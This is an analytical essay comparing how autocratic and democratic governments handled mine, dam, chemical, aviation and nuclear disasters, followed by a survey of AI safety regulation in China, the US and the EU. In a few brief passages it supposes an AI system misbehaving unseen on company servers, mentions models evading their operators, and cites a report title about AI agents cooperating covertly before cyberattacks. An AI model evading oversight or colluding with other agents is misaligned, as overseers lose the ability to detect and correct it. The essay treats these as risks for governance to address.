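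The mine had deceived its inspectors. Its blueprints left out some of the tunnels, which slowed the rescue. A notice board suggested that the company had registered only half of the workers underground that day. Many of them carried no tracking device, and one worker told a Chinese outlet that trackers would have revealed that the company was mining seams without approval. The county's Party chief, who had visited the mine a few months earlier, is now under investigation (Zhang, *In China's coal country, party chief called to account*, 2026). The top mine-safety official in a major coal region is also under investigation, for corruption (ABC News, *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion*, 2026).

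American companies have deceived inspectors in similar ways. Before an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch in West Virginia in 2010, the owner kept two sets of safety records and showed inspectors the one that left out hazards. The company's former chief executive later served a year in prison.

The Chinese government reacted very quickly to the Liushenyu mine accident. By 25 May, 109 mines had stopped work. Safety checks cut national output in June to 9.7% below its level a year earlier, according to Reuters' *China's June coal output falls 9.7% year-on-year after mine accident* (2026). Few elected governments would accept such a large fall in their main source of energy. But regulators had known for two years that the Liushenyu mine was dangerous, and the government used its power to stop work only after people had died.

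Local officials also still hide information about accidents. In October 2026 the state newspaper China Daily reported that two officials had falsified the time of an accident at a mine in Huize, in the south-west (*Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident*, 2026). The report is a small sign of progress, because the central government now lets the press expose some local lies.

### Three disasters under autocracies

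In August 1975 a typhoon stalled over Henan province in central China, and the Banqiao dam collapsed along with about 60 others. Estimates of the deaths range from 26,000 to 240,000, depending partly on whether they include the famine and disease that followed. By most accounts, the hydrologist Chen Xing had recommended 12 sluice gates for the dam, but officials thought this too cautious and built five. They removed Chen from the project, and removed him again later when he kept criticising the dams. The government kept the death toll secret, and few people outside China heard of the disaster until Human Rights Watch described it in 1995. In response to the collapse, Chinese engineers revised the country's flood standards and strengthened other dams.

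India had a similar dam failure four years later, when a flood about three times larger than the spillway could handle destroyed the Machchhu dam in Gujarat. The disaster killed at least 1,800 people and perhaps many more. Journalists reported the deaths at once, but the state government shut down its own inquiry before it had produced its findings.

In April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who later emigrated to the United States, said that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift did not know it was missing. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the cause would have meant admitting that it had broken the treaty. The government blamed tainted meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Some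 prominent Western scientists believed the government's story for years.

Two pathologists in the city hid their notes and tissue samples. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party at the time of the leak, said the military was responsible. In 1994 a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. According to Alibek, Moscow had responded to the accident by continuing anthrax production at a larger plant in Kazakhstan, away from a big city.

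An explosion at a chemical warehouse in the port of Tianjin in August 2015 killed 173 people, most of them firefighters, who hadn't known what was inside. It could not have been hidden, because thousands of people saw or filmed it. The company, Ruihai, was storing dangerous chemicals in far larger quantities than the rules allowed. Local officials had approved the site even though it was about 600 metres from homes and the legal minimum was a kilometre. One of the company's owners was the son of a former port police chief and had concealed his stake.

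After the 2015 Tianjin explosions, censors deleted posts and shut down or suspended about 50 websites for spreading rumours. But within six months the central government published a detailed report on the causes, and courts later jailed 49 people, including officials. The lessons were not widely applied. In 2019 an explosion killed 78 people at a chemical plant in Jiangsu province, where inspectors had found multiple hazards the year before.

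### Two disasters under democracies

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas. The Indian government has recognised more than 5,000 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the plant. A leak had killed a worker there in 1981, and American engineers who inspected the plant in 1982 warned of serious hazards. That year a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, also began to warn in published articles that the plant could destroy the city. By the night of the leak, managers had switched off the plant's refrigeration unit, and other safety equipment was out of service.

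The public knew about the leak immediately, but doctors struggled to treat victims, partly because the company told them too little about the gas. India passed an environmental protection law in 1986 and strengthened its factory rules in 1987. A Union Carbide plant in West Virginia leaked in 1985, and the next year the United States passed a law that made companies tell local people which dangerous chemicals they kept. An Indian court did not convict any of the managers until 2010, when it sentenced them to two years.

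Keswani's articles weaken the argument that free debate prevents disasters. He was free to publish his warnings and did so two years before the disaster, but nobody with power over the plant acted on them.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer parallel to AI because software caused the crashes and the company knew much more about it than the regulator. The software, MCAS, pushed the nose down if a single sensor indicated that the plane was flying at too steep an angle. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to leave MCAS out of pilots' manuals. The FAA had also delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees.

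In October 2018, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, and a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Boeing told airlines about MCAS within two weeks. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. The next day, China became the first country to ground the MAX. The United States grounded it two days later.

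After the crashes, American institutions were good at finding out what had gone wrong. Reporters explained the faulty safety analysis within days of the second crash, Congress published Boeing's internal messages, and a law in December 2020 tightened the FAA's supervision. Boeing paid $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. But in January 2024, a panel blew off another MAX in mid-flight because workers hadn't refitted the bolts that held it in place.

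### Prevention, disclosure and learning

The evidence that democracies are better at prevention is weak. Older democracies protect people from earthquakes better than younger ones, but autocracies with strong ruling parties also do so better than autocracies without them. Engineers or inspectors had recognised the danger beforehand at Banqiao, Bhopal and Boeing, and an elected government did not guarantee that anyone would listen. These cases can't show which regime type fails more often, because I chose ones in which prevention failed, and successes rarely make the news.

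Democracies are better at disclosing accidents, especially those a government could plausibly hide. The world learned the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths after 13 years and the main facts about MCAS after two weeks. The Tianjin explosions were too conspicuous to hide, and Beijing explained them fairly quickly. An AI system that misbehaved on a company's own servers would be much more like Sverdlovsk, since only a few employees would see it. But Boeing's messages show that in a democracy, too, a company can keep a fault from its regulator for years, and the truth may come out only after people have died.

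Learning from accidents depends less on regime type than either side of the debate suggests. China's improvement in coal mine safety is hard to reconcile with Drexel and Kelley's "disaster amnesia", although the repeated explosions at Chinese chemical sites fit it better. The Party had a strong reason to make its mines safer, could count the dead, and could compare provinces year after year. Democracies have also learned from accidents, often slowly and after several of them. Either kind of government would find it harder to learn this way about loss of control of AI, because there is no yearly death toll to reduce and the first serious accident might be too large to learn from.

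## Nuclear accidents

People who compare advanced AI with earlier technologies usually choose nuclear power and weapons. Only a few states have mastered them, a mistake can kill thousands, and rivalry has led governments to hide their work even from their own citizens. Both democracies and autocracies have had serious nuclear accidents, and official inquiries have examined several in detail.

### Mayak and Windscale, 1957

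Mayak, a secret plant in the southern Urals, made plutonium for Soviet bombs. It kept its most radioactive liquid waste in buried tanks that needed constant cooling, because radioactive decay heats the waste. One tank's cooling failed, and nobody repaired it. The instruments were in poor condition, so the staff didn't realise how hot the tank had become. The water boiled away and left a crust of explosive salts, which blew up on 29 September 1957 and spread about two million curies of radioactivity over a strip of land some 300 km long. A curie is roughly the radioactivity of a gram of radium. The authorities moved about 1,100 people out in the first days and some 10,000 more over the next two years, mostly without telling them why.

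A local newspaper explained the glow in the sky as the northern lights. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned the accident in *New Scientist* in 1976, but the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA had known for years that something had happened at Mayak and had kept quiet. The Soviet government admitted the explosion only in 1989. Mayak's engineers improved their waste storage, but the secrecy kept other countries with similar tanks, including the United States, from learning the lesson.

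Eleven days after the explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. It too made plutonium for bombs. Neutrons knock atoms in a reactor's graphite out of place, which stores energy in it, and the operators released this energy from time to time by gently heating the core. This time they thought the first heating hadn't worked everywhere, so they heated the core again, and some of the fuel caught fire. Their instruments weren't in the right places to show the hottest parts of the core, and they had no proper manual for the procedure. The government also wanted material for a hydrogen bomb quickly, and the reactor was producing it with a smaller safety margin than before. Filters on the chimneys, which the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on and other engineers had thought a waste of money, caught much of the radioactivity.

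Britain told the public about the fire almost immediately and soon banned the sale of milk from the surrounding farms. According to the environmental group Bellona, the authorities had about two million litres poured away before lifting the last restrictions on 23 November.

The government was much less open about the causes. An MP had asked for an independent inquiry, but Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, shows that the Atomic Energy Authority appointed the committee itself. Sir William Penney, who ran the British bomb programme, chaired it, and the other members were a deputy director of the Authority's research laboratory and two of its consultants. The committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits in nine days, according to the reprint of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

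The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, refused to publish the original report on the 1957 Windscale fire and ordered a rewrite after officials warned that it would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry, according to Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988). He also feared that it would spoil his chances of a nuclear agreement with the United States. On 8 November, he told the House of Commons that he wanted to give it the "fullest possible information" and, in the same statement, presented a less technical version (Hansard). When an MP asked for the full report in May 1986, days after Chernobyl, the minister cited the papers already published (Hansard, 1986). The original became public in January 1988.

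How much the public missed is debatable. A minister said in 1988 that the newly released records contained nothing new about the causes or effects of the fire (Hansard 1988). According to another reply in Hansard, the Authority's scientists had mentioned the release of polonium, a very toxic element, in *Nature* in 1958. But Macmillan had denied the public the means to judge how well the Authority ran its reactors.

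Britain still learned from the fire. A second committee recommended installing better instruments before restarting Windscale's other reactor (Hansard (1958)), and the Authority eventually decided not to restart it. In 1959 Parliament passed a law that led to an independent inspectorate for commercial reactors, though the Authority's own sites were exempt.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The partial meltdown in Pennsylvania began when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Thinking the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

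Almost the same thing had happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, wrote in a February 1978 memo that operators needed clear instructions not to cut the cooling in such a case. The memo circulated within the company for a year, but the company sent operators no instructions.

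On the first day, the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, played down the accident, and that afternoon Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor told reporters that the company had misled the state. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area, although very little radioactivity had escaped.

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny. It could compel witnesses to testify, and by the end of October it had published the history of the Babcock & Wilcox memo. It blamed the operators less than it blamed their training, the manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which it thought needed a fundamental change of attitude. The industry, afraid that another accident would destroy it, founded an institute that still inspects and grades every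 American nuclear plant. In 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to using false methods to test for leaks before the accident.

### Chernobyl, 1986

The best account of what went wrong at Chernobyl is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes nuclear safety. The agency's advisers wrote it to correct their own 1986 report, which had relied on the Soviet version of events.

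Chernobyl's reactors, a Soviet type called the RBMK, had two dangerous features. First, the cooling water absorbed neutrons, and it absorbed fewer when it boiled into steam, so the nuclear reaction could speed up and make more steam. Second, the control rods, which absorb neutrons to shut the reactor down, each had a length of graphite below them, and graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. When a rod was all the way out, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water, so for the first few seconds an emergency shutdown could increase the power at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

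On the night of 26 April, the staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the pumps. They couldn't reach the planned power level, so they ran the test at 200 megawatts of heat instead of 700 and pulled almost all the rods out to keep the reactor going. The rules required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. But the computer that calculated this figure was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes, and the staff thought the limit was only meant to help them balance the power across the core. When they pressed the emergency button, the rods started down, and the reactor exploded. INSAG's experts think the rods were probably decisive.

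Engineers had discovered the rod flaw at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised design changes and a limit on how far operators could withdraw the rods. Neither followed, and "apparently the matter was forgotten", so operators had no instruction that would have protected them. Chernobyl's staff also didn't know the causes of a 1975 accident at an RBMK near Leningrad, which some experts consider a precursor to the Chernobyl accident.

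Soviet nuclear safety rules were strict, but a Soviet commission reported in 1991 that the RBMK reactor's designers had broken many of them and that the authorities had approved the design anyway. The regulator was not independent enough to resist pressure to produce electricity.

The government evacuated the neighbouring town of Pripyat after a day and a half, but it told the world nothing until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. In August 1986 it sent experts to Vienna, where their openness impressed foreign colleagues. They admitted that steam could make the reactor surge, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported at the time. But they mainly blamed the operators and didn't mention the rods' role, although reports to the Soviet government's own commission had identified some of the design defects by early June. According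 to Nuclear Engineering International, nuclear professionals abroad endorsed the emphasis on human error while stressing how different their own reactors were. Western analysts then found that steam alone couldn't easily explain such a violent surge and suggested the rods as the missing cause. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

By then a Soviet court had sentenced three of the plant's managers to ten years in a labour camp. The authorities had also begun to fix the other RBMKs, with redesigned control rods that took 12 seconds to insert, 24 extra fast-acting rods and fuel that made steam less dangerous. INSAG's experts were told that some of these changes had seemed necessary before the accident.

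Before both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, engineers had seen the fault, but nobody turned their warning into an instruction. The American public learned of the Three Mile Island warning seven months after the accident. The official Soviet account still blamed the operators four years after Chernobyl, and the commission that overturned it started work only in 1990, when the Party was losing control of the country. The IAEA also concluded that Soviet plants had ignored the lessons of Three Mile Island, which had all been published.

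### Fukushima, 2011

The tsunami that hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011 was about 14 metres high, and the plant's defences were designed for about 6. The water disabled most of the emergency generators, the cooling stopped, and three reactors melted down.

The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), knew this could happen. In 2002 a government panel of earthquake experts warned that a large tsunami was possible anywhere along that coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used the warning to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. Managers asked for more research and did not tell the regulator about the figure until four days before the disaster.

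Japan's parliament appointed its own commission, which interviewed more than 1,000 people and reported in July 2012. It called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it had known since 2006 that flooding could cut off all electricity at the plant. In 2000, an inspector from General Electric had told the regulator that TEPCO had falsified safety records. The regulator took two years to act and gave his name to TEPCO.

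Disclosure after the Fukushima accident was poor for a rich democracy. TEPCO took two months to admit that the cores had melted, and in 2016 it conceded that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown". The government had computer forecasts of where the radioactivity would go but didn't publish them for nearly two weeks, and some families fled into its path. But reporters, parliament and the courts brought all this out within a few years.

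In 2012 Japan created a more independent regulator. Every reactor in the country stopped, and most have stayed shut. The IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025) lists 19 as still in suspended operation at the end of 2024. Japanese courts acquitted the TEPCO executives who went on trial for negligence.

Fukushima counts against the view that free debate exposes hazards in time, since Japan had elections, a free press and a warning three years earlier that such a tsunami was possible. It counts equally against the view that Chernobyl was a peculiarly Soviet accident, because the Japanese and Soviet regulators were both too close to the industry they supervised.

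### Two plutonium cities

The plutonium plants at Hanford, in Washington state, and at Mayak polluted their surroundings for decades through routine operations. In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown estimates that each released at least 200 million curies, about twice as much as Chernobyl. She argues that the US and Soviet governments also managed their workers in similar ways. Richland and Ozersk, the towns next to Hanford and Mayak, offered good pay, housing and schools to selected families, who accepted surveillance and asked few questions. Temporary workers, who at Mayak included prisoners and soldiers, did much of the dirtiest work.

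Mayak exposed people to much higher doses than Hanford did, although the totals are similar. From 1949 to 1956, Mayak dumped nearly three million curies of waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from. The waste contained strontium and caesium, which stay dangerous for decades. Hanford's reactors contaminated the Columbia, a far bigger river, mostly with substances that decay within days or weeks. The workers' exposure differed even more. Around 1950, workers in some parts of Mayak received about one sievert a year on average, 50 times today's usual limit. Hanford workers averaged about 0.03 sieverts over their whole careers.

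The contrast between Hanford and its Soviet counterpart is the strongest evidence in the nuclear record that regime type affects safety, although other causes contributed. The Soviet Union was poor, had just lost more than 20 million people in a war, and was trying to match the American bomb, while Hanford's managers had more money and a head start. But the Soviet government could use prison labor and keep villagers from knowing what was in their river, so it had less reason to spend money protecting either group.

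Hanford's managers also acted recklessly. In December 1949 they deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment meant to help detect Soviet plutonium plants, and they did not tell the people living downwind.

Americans had known since August 1945 that Hanford made plutonium, while Ozersk wasn't on any public map. But neither public knew about the pollution for about 40 years. The US Department of Energy released 19,000 pages of records in 1986 after pressure from local campaigners and newspapers, only three years before the Soviet government admitted the Mayak explosion. So elections and a free press did little to speed up disclosure at a secret military plant.

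The two countries differed more in what happened next. People who had lived downwind of Hanford sued its contractors in 1991. The cases took more than 20 years, and most plaintiffs got little or nothing. Sick nuclear workers, however, have been able to claim $150,000 from the federal government since 2000. Russia passed a compensation law in 1993 with much smaller benefits. Nadezhda Kutepova, who helped Mayak's victims go to court, fled to France in 2015 after state television accused her of espionage. In 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, at levels too low to hurt people there. Russia denied responsibility, but a large group of European scientists later concluded that the cloud had probably come from Mayak.

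### Near-accidents with nuclear weapons

Most public information about near-accidents with nuclear weapons concerns American ones. Scott Sagan collected many of them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which Perrow took as support for his theory of normal accidents.

Several nuclear accidents happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm that ordered pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. The fighters were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Tampa, Florida, because someone was running a test tape that simulated an attack just as a satellite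 came over the horizon.

Safety measures sometimes created new dangers. The US Air Force kept a B-52 armed with hydrogen bombs circling near its radar station at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether the station had been destroyed or had merely lost contact. In January 1968 one of these planes caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium. Sagan points out that if the plane had hit the station and set off a nuclear explosion, commanders in the United States could easily have mistaken the accident for the start of a Soviet attack.

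Sagan could write this history because American law let him request classified documents and retired officers were willing to talk. The Pentagon has also published a list of 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Russia has published nothing comparable. In the best-known Soviet case, the duty officer Stanislav Petrov decided in September 1983 that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false. The incident became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Outsiders don't know how many similar cases there were, and they know even less about China's record. Because of this selection effect, a comparison of known incidents would make the United States look like the most careless nuclear power.

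### Counting reactor accidents

Commercial power stations are easier to compare, because a melted core is hard to hide and the IAEA publishes how long reactors have run. Three accidents have melted much of a reactor core. Two were in democracies (Three Mile Island and Fukushima) and one was in an autocracy (Chernobyl). Fukushima counts as one accident because a single tsunami caused all three of its meltdowns.

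The natural unit is the reactor-year, one reactor running for one year. The IAEA counts 20,163 of them worldwide by the end of 2024. Its *Reactor Years Experience, up to 31 Dec. 2004* breaks down the total to that date by country, and its *Country Statistics* lists the reactors each country has now. Combining these with reactors' start-up dates and, roughly, V-Dem's classification of each country at the time gives about 3,000 reactor-years for autocracies. The Soviet Union and its autocratic successors account for some 1,700 of these, China for 600 and communist eastern Europe for 200. The other 500 come from places such as Pakistan, Taiwan before it became a democracy, and India since 2017. Democracies account for the remaining 17,000 or so.

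| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor-years | 17,000 | 3,000 |
| Severe accidents | 2 | 1 |
| Rate per 1,000 reactor-years | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 95% interval for the rate | 0.01 to 0.43 | 0.01 to 1.86 |
| Accidents including partial core damage | 6 | 4 |
| Rate per 1,000 reactor-years | 0.35 | 1.33 |
| 95% interval for the rate | 0.13 to 0.77 | 0.36 to 3.41 |

The autocracies' rate of severe accidents is nearly three times as high, but with so few accidents the difference could be luck. We can estimate how much luck could matter with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. If the true rate in autocracies were 1.86 per 1,000 reactor-years, we would expect 5.6 accidents in 3,000 reactor-years, and the chance of seeing one or none would be only 2.5%. If the true rate were about 0.01, we would expect 0.025 accidents, and the chance of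 seeing even one would again be about 2.5%. Any rate between the two is reasonably compatible with one Chernobyl. The range for democracies lies almost entirely inside the range for autocracies, so the severe accidents alone can't show which kind of state runs reactors more safely.

Including smaller accidents, in which part of the fuel melted or broke up, brings the total to ten. Democracies had four of these smaller accidents, at Fermi 1 in the United States (1966), Chapelcross in Britain (1967) and Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980). Autocracies had three, at Leningrad (1975), Bohunice in Czechoslovakia (1977) and another of Chernobyl's reactors (1982). The intervals still overlap, but less. If the true rates were equal, autocracies would have four or more of the ten accidents about 5% of the time.

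I wouldn't put much weight on that 5%. The list leaves out small experimental reactors, and what counts as partial damage is a matter of judgement. One more democratic case would weaken the result, while undisclosed Soviet accidents would strengthen it. Three of the four autocratic accidents also involved the RBMK, so the difference may be due more to one bad design than to autocracy. China has had no known core damage in its 600 reactor-years, but the chance of that would be about 82% even at the autocracies' rate of 0.33 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years.

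The gap is much wider if we count deaths. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months, and in 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths from radiation among the people most exposed. Other estimates are several times higher. Japan has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima and more than 2,300 to the strain of evacuation and displacement. Nobody expects measurable deaths from Three Mile Island. These figures work out to roughly 1,300 deaths per 1,000 reactor-years in autocracies and 135 in democracies. If we leave out the evacuation deaths, which nobody has counted in the same way for Chernobyl, the democratic figure falls almost to zero.

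A Poisson interval would be meaningless here, because deaths from the same accident aren't independent. Nearly all the harm on each side comes from a single event. Some of the difference is luck, because the wind at Fukushima carried most of the radioactivity out over the Pacific. Some is engineering, since the RBMK had no strong containment building around the reactor, although Britain's early power stations didn't either.

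Part of the difference comes from how the governments behaved after the accidents. In 1957 Britain stopped the sale of milk around Windscale within days. After Chernobyl in 1986, Soviet officials were slow to warn people in the countryside, and many children went on drinking milk that contained radioactive iodine. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people who had been children or teenagers in the affected areas, and the milk caused a large share of them. Most patients survived, because thyroid cancer is usually treatable.

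## What governments and AI developers have done so far

No AI accident has yet killed people on the scale of Chernobyl, so regimes can't be compared by AI death tolls. But governments have passed laws, some developers have published tests while others have not, and the United States and China have held talks. These actions are better evidence than speeches about safety, which are easy to make.

### China

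China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, earlier than any other large country. Before a company opens a chatbot to the public, it has to pass a security assessment and register the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. No American law requires this kind of approval before a public release.

A technical standard from February 2024, which became a national standard in November 2025, sets out the test. The developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer also writes 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

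The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others include discrimination, stolen trade secrets and breaches of privacy. The list doesn't include help with making a pathogen or models that evade their operators, though the 2024 text briefly mentions that developers should watch for both. HRIC (2026), a group that campaigns for human rights in China, cites a July 2026 report that found these standards increasingly include political requirements. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it easy to treat censorship as part of AI safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns foreigners seeking common ground with China that key parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

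Since September 2025, companies in China have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a visible mark and another hidden in the file. In July 2026 the government began enforcing rules on AI companions. According to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, platforms with more than 100,000 monthly users of these chatbots must send the regulator a security assessment, and before the deadline ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down the features that let users create them. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the rules also ban AI partners for minors. Companies take binding rules seriously, but these rules address misinformation and emotional dependence, which are real harms that have little to do with loss of control.

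China addresses the more extreme dangers of AI mostly through non-binding documents. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Its third edition came out in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. TC260 now has a working group on AI safety and has proposed eight standards for AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), six of them for the next year or two. Its report on agents concentrates on leaked data and unauthorised actions, but also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

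Such standards could become a condition for releasing a model, as the content standard did. How soon that could happen depends on how urgent officials think the problem is. AI Safety in China reported that in late 2025 a large state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. CAICT, a state research academy, has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how companies can register to take its tests. Registration is voluntary, so companies that expect poor results can choose not to take part.

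The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. In Chinese it is called a research network, and it links existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. The Carnegie Endowment treats it as evidence of how fast China's discussion of catastrophic risk is changing. Neither CnAISDA nor its American counterpart has the legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

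Xi attended China's largest AI conference, in Shanghai, for the first time on 17 July 2026. He called for shared rules and technical standards, and in November he urged China and the United States to keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These statements matter because Xi's words become policy in China. If they lead to anything, the first sign will probably be a test for dangerous abilities added to the assessment that every public chatbot in China already has to pass.

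### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on the safety of advanced AI. The most important rules come from California, where most leading American developers are based. Its law SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a summary of their assessment before releasing a model, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

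SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but lets it rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't set a level of danger at which a company has to stop. The state therefore can't prevent a company from lowering its standards, although the public can see the change.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. It takes effect in January 2027.

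The US federal government has put more effort into blocking state AI laws than into writing its own. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July. In December Trump signed an executive order setting up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of these measures usually argued that differing state rules would slow American companies in the race with China.

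ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* traces the change in the administration's view of the danger to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models followed, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, 2026). The White House then announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it (*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, the same newsletter's August 2026 issue). Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its maker had connections in government.

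On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January, so the auditors may start work before the standards exist. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline or fails an audit.

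### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the broadest AI law in any democracy. Since February 2025 it has banned a few uses, including social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It is the only law discussed here that restricts what the state may do with AI, although it exempts military and national security uses.

Developers of general-purpose models have also had duties under the Act since August 2025. The strictest apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of those models must test them for severe risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine companies that break these rules, and can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is little enforcement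 to judge.

Other parts of the Act have been delayed. Rules for AI in high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, were due to take effect in August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone most of them to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products such as machinery to August 2028. The technical standards weren't ready, and many politicians feared that the rules would put European companies further behind American and Chinese ones.

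China softened its draft rules in 2023 for much the same reason, and American politicians cite the AI race when they criticize state AI laws. Three different political systems have loosened or delayed AI rules for fear of falling behind. This is largely what people who think rivalry matters more than regime type would expect.

| Law | In force | What developers must do | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
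| China's generative AI rules | August 2023 | Pass an assessment, mostly of content, and register before public launch | Set by other laws; regulators can also suspend a service |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and assessments, and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California, with faster reporting | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
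| EU AI Act (largest models) | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Test for severe risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small: a million dollars is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company subject to them, while a fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue for any company. China's regulator has the strongest power, since it can keep a product off the market until it passes review, but it mostly uses that power to control what chatbots say. So the autocracy has the stricter procedure, while the democracies' rules address catastrophic risk more directly but mostly leave companies to assess it themselves.

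### Protection for whistleblowers

These laws also affect whether a warning from inside a company reaches anyone. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what has happened. The law doesn't protect an engineer who goes to a newspaper, or one who hears of a problem in another team's work.

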